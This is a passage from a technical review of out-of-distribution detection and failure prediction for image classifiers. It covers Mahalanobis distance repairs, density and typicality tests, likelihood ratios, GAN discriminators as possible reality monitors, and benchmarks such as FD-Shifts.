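When a network trained on CIFAR-10 was shown pictures of house numbers, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 and an FPR95 of 67.5%. The plain Mahalanobis distance improved these to 0.94 and 45.5%. The full method also measures distances in earlier layers, takes a weighted sum, and nudges each image slightly towards its nearest class before scoring it. It reached an AUROC of 0.99 and an FPR95 of 3.6%.

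### Two repairs

The distance adds up contributions from every direction in feature space, including directions that have nothing to do with what the object is. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* that this harms detection most when unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones. In a CIFAR-100 network, unfamiliar images stood out along the 120 directions with the largest variance. The remaining directions contributed much of the total distance, but they contributed about as much for familiar images as for unfamiliar ones.

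Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts $d_0$, the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data regardless of class, from the distance to the nearest class. Suppose two classes have means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with a variance of 1 in each direction. A cow is at (0, 0), and a real sign with an unusual background is at (3, 3). Both are at distance 9 from the nearest class, so they get the same plain score. The single Gaussian has its mean at (0, 0), with a variance of 10 along the first feature and 1 along the second. The cow's distance to this Gaussian is 0 and the sign's is 9.9, so their relative distances are 9 and −0.9.

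With CIFAR-10 images as the unfamiliar set, the relative distance raised the CIFAR-100 network's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81, and on a genomics benchmark it raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.69. These results were only slightly higher than those of softmax confidence, a simpler score that reached 0.80 and 0.67 on the same tasks. The relative distance made little difference for some stronger networks. In a large vision model pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 0.94 and the relative distance 0.93.

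In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found a different fault, which is that the distance often depends mostly on the length of the feature vector. If the features were Gaussian with a shared covariance, the vectors within a class would all have nearly the same length. In many networks the lengths vary widely, and longer vectors get larger distances whether or not the input is familiar. A plain black image barely activates the network, so it produces a short vector and can pass as familiar.

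Müller and Hein repair the distance by dividing every feature vector by its length before computing anything, so that (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). Over 44 ImageNet models and five sets of unfamiliar images, this cut the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 52.7% for softmax confidence and 53.0% for energy. It improved results for 41 of the 44 models, and two of the three exceptions had well-behaved lengths to begin with. The improvement was largest on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image. In one network, the original distance accepted over 10% of the images for 14 of the 17 kinds, while the normalised distance did so for none.

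*MahaVar* (2026) treats this version as the state of the art and adds a term for how much an input's distances vary from class to class. But the plain distance can fail badly in new settings. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a study of classifiers for brain-wave recordings, it detected shuffled channels and changed sampling rates better than scores based on the network's predictions did. It did worse than chance when a filter had removed the slow waves, tending to rate the filtered recordings as more normal than the intact ones. Perhaps removing part of the signal shortens the feature vectors, as with black images, but the study does not establish this.

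### Different inputs, same features

No distance can separate two inputs that produce the same features. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "feature collapse" for cases where a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same place as familiar ones. The paper illustrates this with a network that separates two clusters of points in a plane. Training squeezes the whole plane almost onto a line, and a point from an empty region ends up on top of one of the clusters.

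Their remedy constrains the network so that distances between features stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

$$a\,\|x - x'\| \;\leq\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\leq\; b\,\|x - x'\|$$

The lower bound, with $a > 0$, prevents different inputs from merging, and the upper bound prevents small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. With the constraint, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers rose from 0.50 to 0.96 in one design and from 0.88 to 0.96 in another. These designs use a different distance-based score, and the constrained and unconstrained networks also had different architectures, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain. The constraint also doesn't guarantee that the features preserve the differences that matter, because two photographs of the same sign in different light can have very different pixel values.

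An ordinary classifier isn't trained to keep differences that don't help it classify. Li and colleagues trained one network on cars and trucks, and another on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The second learned to tell its three classes apart with about 95% accuracy, and they then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

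Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" on four ImageNet networks to find out how much of the problem lies in the features and how much in the distance. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns from examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features, although a real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar ones in advance. It still made mistakes on the harder image sets, and its error stayed above 5% even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

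The distance itself accounted for much of the rest. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that worked best for a given unfamiliar set, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the 32 best directions for detecting ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at detecting textures and at detecting plants and animals from another collection. The relative distance is designed to discount irrelevant directions using only familiar data, but it gave little or no improvement on vision transformers.

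Another of their experiments counts against the idea that the distance works because it models the features accurately. They gradually replaced the measured covariance of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into ordinary distance. As they did so, the Gaussian model fitted familiar features steadily worse but detected ImageNet-OOD steadily better. A better fit evidently doesn't always make a better detector, though Müller and Hein may be right to attribute the gains in their own networks to a better Gaussian fit.

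Training affects which information the features lose. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared a language model before and after fine-tuning it for specific classification tasks. Fine-tuning raised the distance's AUROC for detecting new classes from 0.74 to 0.89. It lowered AUROC from 0.93 to 0.72 for detecting a different style of text on the same task, such as long film reviews instead of one-sentence ones. The features steadily lost information about sentence length during fine-tuning. Length is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, but it makes the long reviews easy to detect. Training methods that preserve more of the original features recovered part of the lost AUROC, which supports the explanation that losing this kind of information caused the drop.

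### The familiarity hypothesis

Even when an unfamiliar object does produce distinctive features, they may be distinctive because familiar features are missing. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that detectors based on the largest logit succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. For example, a network that has learned to respond to the red borders and white lettering of signs has no unit for horns. It gives a cow a low top logit because few of its sign features respond to the cow.

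In Dietterich and Guyer's CIFAR-10 network, images of known classes activated about ten features above a given level, and images of new classes activated about six. To find which features depend on the object rather than its background, they blurred the object in each photograph and recorded which features changed. In the new-class photograph with the lowest top logit, that logit was about 7.5 below the average for its class. Weak responses from features that normally detect the object and support the class accounted for 6.2 of that shortfall.

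If the hypothesis is right, a partly hidden familiar object should look new, and blurring known objects did reduce AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. The hypothesis also implies that a cow next to a yield sign should go unnoticed, because the sign supplies all the familiar features. Dietterich and Guyer suggest scoring each object separately in such cases. They compare the networks to kittens that other researchers raised among only vertical or only horizontal lines. Those kittens were later almost blind to lines in the other direction.

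Dietterich and Guyer used the hypothesis, which is about logits, to predict that Mahalanobis distance would do worse, because it weights every feature in the same way for all classes. In their tests on CIFAR-10 it did, with an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.88 for the largest logit. In Müller and Hein's averages, the plain distance did better, with an FPR95 of 42.5% against 49.0% for the largest logit. How the network was trained seems to matter a great deal. For one ResNet-50 in their comparison, the distance had an FPR95 of 49.5% and the largest logit 75.8%, while for another ResNet-50, trained differently, the figures were 95.5% and 48.4%.

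Mahalanobis distance can in principle detect unusual combinations of features as well as missing ones. But it can only use features the network learned in training, so it can't detect horns, for example, if nothing in the layer responds to them.

### Access to the layer and rarity

Of the detectors discussed so far, Mahalanobis distance comes closest to meeting the second requirement for a reality monitor, access to the perceptual activity. It takes the network's hidden features as input, including directions that don't affect the logits. If a fault inside the network changed those features while the photograph stayed the same, the distance could change too.

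The detector has access to only one layer, though, and the choice of layer matters. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) applies the normalised distance to an early and a late layer of the same network and gets very different separations between familiar and unfamiliar images. Engineers often combine several layers, but weights tuned on one kind of unfamiliar image may not suit another. Choosing a layer is a practical problem similar to the one Phillips and Brown raise when they complain that PRM does not specify which level of the visual hierarchy the monitor tags.

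The distance seems to measure only how rare the layer's state is, so access to that state alone does not make the score a measure of whether the object is really there. A real stop sign seen from a strange angle can produce rare features. If the software carries over a stop sign from an earlier frame, the features are ordinary and are the same distance from the "stop" mean as when the sign was in view.

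With a single feature, Mahalanobis distance is $(h - \mu)^2/\sigma^2$, the square of Michel's signal-to-noise ratio $(a - \mu)/\sigma$, but the two use different values of $\mu$. Michel's $\mu$ is the average activity when nothing is there, so a high value is evidence that something is present. The detector uses the average activity when a member of the class is there, so a high value is evidence that the input is not a member. Normalising the features adds to the difference by discarding the overall amount of activity, which Michel's cue depends on. An engineer could supply Michel's baseline by fitting the mean and variance to the network's activity on empty roads, but the carried-over stop sign would still pass, because its activity is as far above that baseline as a real sign's.

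## Density models and the discriminators of generative adversarial networks

Mahalanobis distance amounts to fitting a simple density to a classifier's hidden features, with one Gaussian around each class mean. Deep generative models fit a much more flexible density and can fit it directly to the photographs, without labels or a classifier. Such a model gives every possible input $x$ a density $p(x)$, also called its likelihood, and the detector score is $\log p(x)$.

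Training raises the average of $\log p(x)$ over the training images. Unlike an ordinary classifier's energy score, the density has to add up to one over all possible images, so raising it around road signs lowers it elsewhere. A low $p(x)$ therefore seems the natural sign of an anomaly. Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994 rejecting such inputs, because the training data probably included too few similar examples for the classifier to be reliable on them.

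### House numbers that outscore the training data

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea on three kinds of model. Glow, a flow model, converts each image reversibly into numbers with a Gaussian distribution and computes $p(x)$ exactly. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the previous ones and multiplies the probabilities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each image into a short code and approximates $p(x)$.

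They report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 on images of house numbers, which were not in its training data. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, and the density of a typical house-number image is higher by a factor of roughly $2^{3300}$. A detector that flags low likelihoods would therefore reject the CIFAR-10 photographs before the house numbers.

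The other two kinds of model also gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers, as did an average of five Glow models. Glow trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. With the datasets reversed, however, a model trained on house numbers gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs, as one would hope.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by the variance of the pixels. Suppose a model treats each pixel value as Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. If new data have the same mean but variance $\tau^2$, their average log-density per value is

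$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{\tau^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This increases as $\tau^2$ shrinks. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, data with a variance of 0.8 score 0.1 higher per value than the training data, which adds up to about 307 over 3,072 values. The average pixel values of the two datasets are close, but the variance of the house numbers is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. In the paper's phrase, the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10. Fading images towards grey raised their likelihood further, and images of one constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. If a car's camera failed and sent a blank frame, this detector might well rate it as more familiar than any image of a road.

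This matters for Michel's suggestion that a reality monitor could use predictability as a cue, because $-\log p(x)$ is the standard measure of surprise in information theory. But the surprise of a single image is probably the wrong quantity. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the cue in terms of predicting the next percept from earlier ones, which a density model of single photographs does not do. A falling ball is predictable in this sense, while a hallucination caused by random noise is not.

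### Typical samples and peak density

The CIFAR-10 model gives house numbers a high density, but it never generates anything like a house number. This is possible because, when there are many dimensions, a region of high density can have so little volume that the model has almost no probability of generating a sample from it.

In a Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each, a sample's squared distance from the centre is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1. The distance is therefore close to $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The density at distance $r$ is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, so it is about $e^{500}$, or $10^{217}$, times higher at the centre than where the samples are. Samples still almost never land near the centre because there is so little space there. The volume within distance $r$ grows as $r^{1000}$, which more than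 makes up for the falling density out to where the samples are.

The region that contains nearly all the samples is the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose flagging inputs outside it, whether their likelihood is too low or too high. Their test takes a batch of $M$ images and accepts it if

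$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \;-\; H\right| \leq \epsilon$$

Here $H$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training images, and held-out images from the same source determine the tolerance $\epsilon$. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and 100% of batches of ten. It flagged about 1% of familiar batches.

The need for batches is a serious limitation, since a car has to brake for a single cow. The test also fails when two datasets have similar likelihoods. With Glow trained on ImageNet, the test flagged only 2% of pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs and 74% of batches of 25. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR-10 photographs overlapped so closely that no tolerance could separate them.

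Li and colleagues object that "typical" has no single meaning. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the point whose coordinates are all 1 is 31.6 from the centre, so it passes the distance test. But the average of a sample's coordinates should be within a few hundredths of 0, and this point's average is 1, more than 31 standard deviations away. The centre fails the distance test but has a typical average. Testing for typicality therefore requires choosing which property to check, and the best choice depends on which anomalies will turn up.

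### Dividing out the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep the likelihood but correct it with a second model. Their main application is identifying bacteria from DNA, where the input to a classifier often comes from species that were undiscovered when it was trained. A generative model of known bacteria separated new species from known ones with an AUROC of only 0.626. Its likelihoods depended heavily on the proportion of Gs and Cs in a sequence, which can be similar in unrelated bacteria.

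The second model has the same design, but its training sequences have some of their letters replaced at random, typically 10% to 20%. The replacements destroy the specific patterns that identify a species and mostly preserve the general statistics. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

$$\log \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{background}}(x)}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the scenery in a road photograph contributes −4,900 to the log-likelihood and a sign contributes −100, for a total of −5,000. In a second photograph, plainer scenery contributes −4,700 and a cow contributes −200, for a higher total of −4,900. If the background model gives the same values for the scenery, but −130 for the sign and −190 for the cow, subtracting its totals cancels the scenery. The log-likelihood ratios are then 30 for the sign and −10 for the cow, so the sign now scores higher.

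The ratio raised AUROC on the bacteria to 0.755, which still leaves about a quarter of pairs in the wrong order. The method assumes that both models capture the background equally well, and the engineer has to choose how many letters to replace, ideally by testing on another set of unfamiliar inputs.

### Density depends on the coordinates

A better generative model might seem to be the obvious remedy for these failures. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a model with exactly the right density could fail. Whether an object is anomalous should not depend on how we write down its measurements, so they propose that a detector with unlimited data should give the same verdicts after any continuous, reversible change of coordinates. Density does not satisfy this principle. In one dimension, if $z = f(x)$, then

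$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

The density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where $f$ pushes them together. Suppose the brightness $x$ of an object lies between 0 and 1 and has the density $2x$. A dark object at 0.2 has a density of 0.4, and a bright one at 0.8 has 1.6. If another camera stores $z = x^3$, the new density is $2x/(3x^2) = 2/(3x)$, which is 3.33 for the dark object and 0.83 for the bright one. The bright object is now less "familiar" than the dark one, although both cameras record the same information. If a camera stored $x^2$, every object would have a density of 1, and neither density nor typicality could distinguish one object from another.

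Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable choice of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of points by density. They also prove that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly without changing the distribution. One of their examples, which uses ordinary pixel values, is a mostly black image in which about one pixel in a thousand is white. The white pixels have nearly the same colour values, while the black ones are spread over a range a thousand times larger, so the two groups have the same density. The only low-density pixels are a particular dark grey that a viewer would hardly notice.

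The argument shows that density detection is not guaranteed to work, but it does not show that it fails on real photographs. Le Lan and Dinh accept that engineers rarely choose coordinates that would mislead a detector, although camera settings and image processing change the coordinates without anyone considering the effect on density. The formula also applies only to continuous data. Relabeling discrete data, such as DNA letters and stored pixel values, does not change the probabilities, but choosing which things to count as the same value raises a similar problem.

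A likelihood ratio avoids the problem, because the factor $|f'(x)|$ appears in both densities and cancels. Ratios also have a clearer justification, since by Bayes' rule the odds that $x$ comes from the unfamiliar source are proportional to its density under that source divided by its density under the familiar one. But to use a ratio, the engineer has to guess what unfamiliar inputs look like. Ren and colleagues' background model is one such guess, but a detector trained on road signs may be shown a cow, which doesn't look much like a scrambled road sign.

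### Better models and worse detectors

Li and colleagues give a small example in which the correct density is not the best detector. Familiar values come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model with the correct mean of 0 separates them with an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the model's mean far to the left makes it fit the familiar data worse but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because the score then ranks smaller values as more familiar. If the unfamiliar values were centred on −2 instead, the same badly fitting model would have an AUROC of 0.08.

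The same conflict appeared in their experiment with Mahalanobis distance, where a worse fit gave better detection, and in their experiment with flow models. They trained flow models of various sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 photographs. The models with the poorest fit were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point AUROC fell as the fit improved.

One reason is that a good density model captures distinctions that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose half the training images show dogs, split equally among 1,000 breeds, and half show cats, split equally among 10 breeds. Each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the images and each cat breed 5%, so an accurate model assigns any particular dog a likelihood 100 times lower than any particular cat. This correctly reflects how common the breeds are in the training data, but it doesn't help detect an out-of-distribution image, such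 as one of an aeroplane.

Li and colleagues also tested a diffusion transformer, a more modern image generator, trained on ImageNet. The network learns to remove noise added to images, and its remaining error, the diffusion loss, gives an approximate bound on the likelihood. As a detector score, the loss worked fairly well on photographs of plants and animals from another collection but failed badly on textures. The network often reconstructed noisy textures accurately although it had never trained on them, presumably because it had learned general facts about edges and patterns that also apply to textures. The test covers one score from one model, and other researchers have built diffusion detectors that work differently, for example by having the model fill in missing parts of an image.

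### What a GAN discriminator learns

The discriminator of a generative adversarial network (GAN) is more closely related to the reality monitor, since it inspired PRM. A GAN has two networks. The generator turns random numbers into synthetic images. The discriminator receives real and synthetic images and, for each image $x$, outputs $D(x)$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell real images from synthetic ones and the generator to produce images that the discriminator rates as real.

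Given equal numbers of real and synthetic images, the discriminator's training maximises the average of $\log D(x)$ over the real ones plus the average of $\log(1 - D(x))$ over the synthetic ones. Any particular image $x$ contributes

$$p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1 - D(x))$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ are the densities of the real and synthetic images. To find the best value of $D(x)$, we set the derivative to zero:

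$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{D(x)} - \frac{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}{1 - D(x)} = 0 \qquad \text{so} \qquad D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum. An image that is three times as likely to come from the real source as from the generator gets $D = 0.75$.

Rearranging gives $D/(1-D) = p_{\text{data}}/p_{\text{gen}}$. An ideal discriminator therefore computes a likelihood ratio with the generator as the background model, and a change of coordinates doesn't affect this ratio. A rare image can score high if the generator produces it even more rarely, so unlike the other detectors' scores, the discriminator's score indicates where the image came from. This is much closer to the third requirement for a reality monitor than a rarity score is.

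If training succeeds perfectly, however, the generator's images have the same distribution as the real ones ($p_{\text{gen}} = p_{\text{data}}$), and $D(x) = 1/2$ for every image that either source produces. The output then carries no information about the source, and a threshold would accept every image or none. A brain would be in the same position if its imagery matched perception in every property that the monitor could detect. PRM does not require imagery to imitate perception this closely. The monitor could also use cues from outside the imagery, such as whether the person is deliberately controlling it.

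Anomalies are a separate problem. If neither the real source nor the generator ever produces a cow, both densities are zero and the formula gives 0/0. Training then doesn't constrain $D$ for cows, and the discriminator may well rate one as real. The practical evidence is thin. Nalisnick and colleagues left GANs out of their likelihood experiments because nobody had a reliable way to compute a GAN's likelihood. They cite a 2018 comparison by Škvára and colleagues, in which GANs and VAEs beat a simple nearest-neighbour method only when the experimenters could use known outliers to choose the settings. The comparison is old and does not isolate the discriminator, but it is consistent with the expectation that a discriminator needs examples of what it should reject.

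### From a GAN to a reality monitor

Butlin and colleagues call the GAN discriminator "comparable" to PRM's monitor. On a loose reading, a GAN meets the indicators HOT-1 and HOT-2, since one part is generative and the other separates real from unreal. But Michel and Lau judged that no AI system of the time performed all of a reality monitor's tasks, and this judgement applies to GANs too.

An ordinary GAN falls short as a reality monitor in several ways. Its discriminator receives images rather than perceptual states. It gives the whole image a single score, and no system forms beliefs from that score. Michel compares the brain's sensory systems to generators, but some of a sensory system's output is a response to the world, whereas everything a GAN's generator produces is synthetic by definition.

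The neuroscientist Samuel Gershman proposed a design in 2019 that comes closer. As Butlin and colleagues describe it, a perception network turns sensory data into perceptual representations. A generator works in the opposite direction, sampling a synthetic representation and then producing synthetic sensory data to match. The discriminator receives sensory data and a representation as a pair and is trained to identify which network the pair came from. A threshold on its output would supply PRM's "real" tag.

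This design gives the discriminator access to perceptual states, so it could in principle catch the stop-sign representation that lingers after the car has passed the sign. The discriminator would see a picture of empty road paired with a representation of a stop sign. Each is ordinary on its own, but the perception network would not normally pair them. If the generator still made such mismatched pairs, the discriminator would learn to reject them.

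But as the generator improves, it stops making such mismatches, and the formula gives 0/0 for them, as it does for cows. If training succeeds perfectly, the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every pair that either network produces. To get a working monitor, an engineer would therefore have to keep supplying mismatches, for example by pairing representations from one video frame with pictures from a later one.

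## Predicting a classifier's errors versus detecting unfamiliar inputs

The GAN discriminator's score is about where an image came from. An engineer deciding whether a car should act on a label cares about the image's origin mainly as a clue to whether the label is wrong. Failure prediction scores how likely the classifier's answer is to be wrong, while novelty detection scores how unlike the training data an input is, whether or not the answer is right. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested softmax confidence on both tasks, but many later detectors aimed at only one.

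### Two labels for each image

The same score can serve either purpose. The difference lies in the labels that researchers use to grade it. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer for an image $x$ and $y$ is the correct answer, the failure label is 1 when $f(x) \neq y$ and 0 otherwise. The outlier label is 1 when the image comes from a different source than the training data, whatever the classifier answers. The two labels can combine in four ways:

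| | Familiar source | Unfamiliar source |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | A clear yield sign, labeled "yield" | A stop sign in a foreign style, labeled "stop" |
| **Wrong answer** | A yield sign under snow, labeled "stop" | A cow, labeled "yield" |

A perfect failure predictor flags the bottom row, and a perfect novelty detector flags the right-hand column.

Suppose the car's camera takes 1,000 photographs of signs. Of these, 800 are from familiar roads, and the classifier mislabels 40 of them. The other 200 show known types of sign in a foreign style, and the classifier mislabels 50. A perfect novelty detector flags all 200 foreign signs, which catches 50 of the 90 errors but also flags 150 photographs that the classifier labels correctly. Flagging 200 photographs at random would catch only about 18 errors, so novelty helps predict errors. But a perfect failure predictor would flag all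 90 errors and nothing else.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call the set of inputs that a network answers correctly its "model scope", and argue that safety monitors should detect inputs outside this set. The scope depends on the network, so retraining can change which photographs the network gets wrong, and therefore which are labelled as failures, without changing which are labelled as outliers.

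Outlier labels are also harder to define than failure labels. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. No step clearly marks where the photographs became out-of-distribution. Failure labels don't require that boundary, although someone still has to decide whether a badly washed-out photograph of a dog should be labeled a dog.

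To find the most safety novelty detection could provide, the researchers simulated a perfect detector by giving it the outlier labels. They used 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, all of the detector's flags were correct, but in most tests it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. It missed more errors, and raised needless flags, when the images were familiar ones that had been blurred, brightened, pixelated or altered slightly to deceive the classifier.

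The 7% depends on the mix of images. If a classifier with 90% accuracy on familiar images is given equal numbers of familiar and new-class images, a perfect novelty detector catches 100 of every 110 errors. With fewer new-class images, it would catch a smaller share of the errors.

Real detectors also ranked differently on the two targets. Of the six that Guérin and colleagues tested, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of unfamiliar images. It records the range of hidden features that each class produces in training and flags anything outside those ranges. A simple version caught slightly more errors, 77% rather than 75%, when the researchers fitted it without the training images that the classifier got wrong. Those images are training data, so a novelty detector should be fitted on them, but a detector meant to predict failures should flag images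 like them.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared detectors from several research fields that all aimed to catch a classifier's errors but tested their methods separately. Its benchmark, FD-Shifts, includes softmax confidence, entropy, the largest logit, Mahalanobis distance, and scores averaged over 50 runs of a network with some units randomly switched off. It also includes methods that learn a confidence score, such as ConfidNet, a second network that estimates the probability the classifier gives to the true class.

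The benchmark uses six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides. Some test images come from the same source as the training images. Others are corrupted, for example by noise or blur, or show an unfamiliar variety of a known class, such as a new breed of ape for a classifier that sorts apes from bears. The rest show new classes.

FD-Shifts grades detectors by AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of images whose labels the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted labels that are wrong. Loosening the threshold raises coverage from 0 to 1, and AURC is the average risk along the way:

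$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 \text{risk}(c)\, dc$$

A lower average risk is better. Suppose a classifier labels five photographs and gets one wrong. If the mislabeled photograph has the lowest score, the risk is 0 until the system accepts all five, when it rises to 1/5, and the average is 0.04. If it has the third-highest score, the five risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and the average is 0.157. If it has the highest score, the average is 0.457.

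AURC also falls when the classifier makes fewer errors. This matters because some methods change the classifier during training. If the metric measured only how well errors are detected, a method could score well despite making the classifier worse, because the errors it introduced were easy to detect.

With a vision transformer, softmax confidence had an AURC of 86.1 on familiar wildlife photographs (in thousandths, as in all the benchmark's figures), against 188 for Mahalanobis distance. When a classifier of house numbers was given CIFAR-10 photographs as the new classes, Mahalanobis distance did better, with 48.8 against 52.7. The wildlife gap may partly reflect different trained classifiers, because Jaeger and colleagues elsewhere report 177 for softmax confidence on the same kind of test. Their CIFAR-100 figures are consistent, and they show a similar pattern:

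| Test images for a CIFAR-100 transformer | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

These figures can be compared within a row but not between rows. In the last three rows, every accepted new-class image counts as an error, so even a perfect ranking would have a high AURC. Jaeger and colleagues also removed the familiar images that the classifier got wrong from those tests, to isolate the detection of new classes.

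Mahalanobis distance beats the softmax scores only on new classes, and only on some of those. None of the published methods beat the softmax scores across the whole range of tests. Earlier comparisons may have underrated softmax confidence, because computers often round high confidences to exactly 1, which erases the differences between them. On familiar CIFAR-10 images, a transformer's confidence predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.86 at the usual 32-bit precision and 0.95 at 64-bit precision.

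Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, similarly found that none of the more advanced scores consistently beat softmax confidence at predicting errors on familiar kinds of image. They used six medical datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. Softmax confidence had an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, but on most of them a threshold that accepted 80% of the correct answers still let through a large share of the errors.

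AURC has its own fault, which is that it gives too much weight to errors with very high scores. In the example of five photographs, moving the error from last place to third adds 0.117 to AURC, while moving it from third to first adds 0.300. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes AUGRC to correct this. AUGRC divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all images instead of the number of accepted images. It gives 0.04, 0.12 and 0.20 for the same three positions, so each move of two places adds 0.08. On five of six datasets, switching to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of 13 scores, so small differences in AURC probably mean little.

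### Why energy can improve on one target and get worse on the other

*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) explains how progress on novelty detection can harm failure prediction. The images fall into three groups: familiar images the classifier labels correctly, familiar images it mislabels, and unfamiliar images from new classes. Novelty detection has to separate the unfamiliar images from both familiar groups. A system meant to act only on correct answers has to separate the correctly labeled images from both other groups. The two goals conflict over the mislabeled familiar images, which should get a high confidence score for novelty detection but a low one for failure prediction.

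Xia and Bouganis compared energy with softmax confidence on a classifier for 200 ImageNet classes, using photographs of plants as the unfamiliar images. Energy was better at detecting the unfamiliar images overall, but no better than softmax confidence at separating them from correctly classified familiar images. Its whole advantage came from giving misclassified familiar images higher scores, closer to those of the correctly classified ones.

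The earlier example of a sign that looks equally like "yield" and "stop" shows how this can happen. The sign's energy score is typical of familiar inputs, but its low softmax confidence correctly indicates that the label may be wrong. Ordinary training fits the softmax probabilities to the frequency of each label given the image, which helps explain why they predict errors better than scores that discard them.

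### Newer benchmarks and vision-language models

Later work mostly confirms this division. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores using AURC and AUGRC. Simple scores based on the softmax probabilities were best at predicting errors on familiar images, in both convolutional networks and transformers. For unfamiliar images, the best score depended on the network and on how much the images differed from the training data. In convolutional networks, energy and the largest logit did well when the difference was small, and scores based on the geometry of the hidden features became more competitive as it grew. The literature review in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also concludes that elaborate scores rarely beat simple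 ones at predicting failures.

The pattern is even stronger in vision-language models such as CLIP, which classify a picture by comparing it with written class names. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several scores predicted CLIP's errors on ten datasets, with subjects from flowers to aircraft. Softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.82, the largest logit 0.65 and energy 0.59. On one dataset of everyday objects, energy did slightly worse than guessing.

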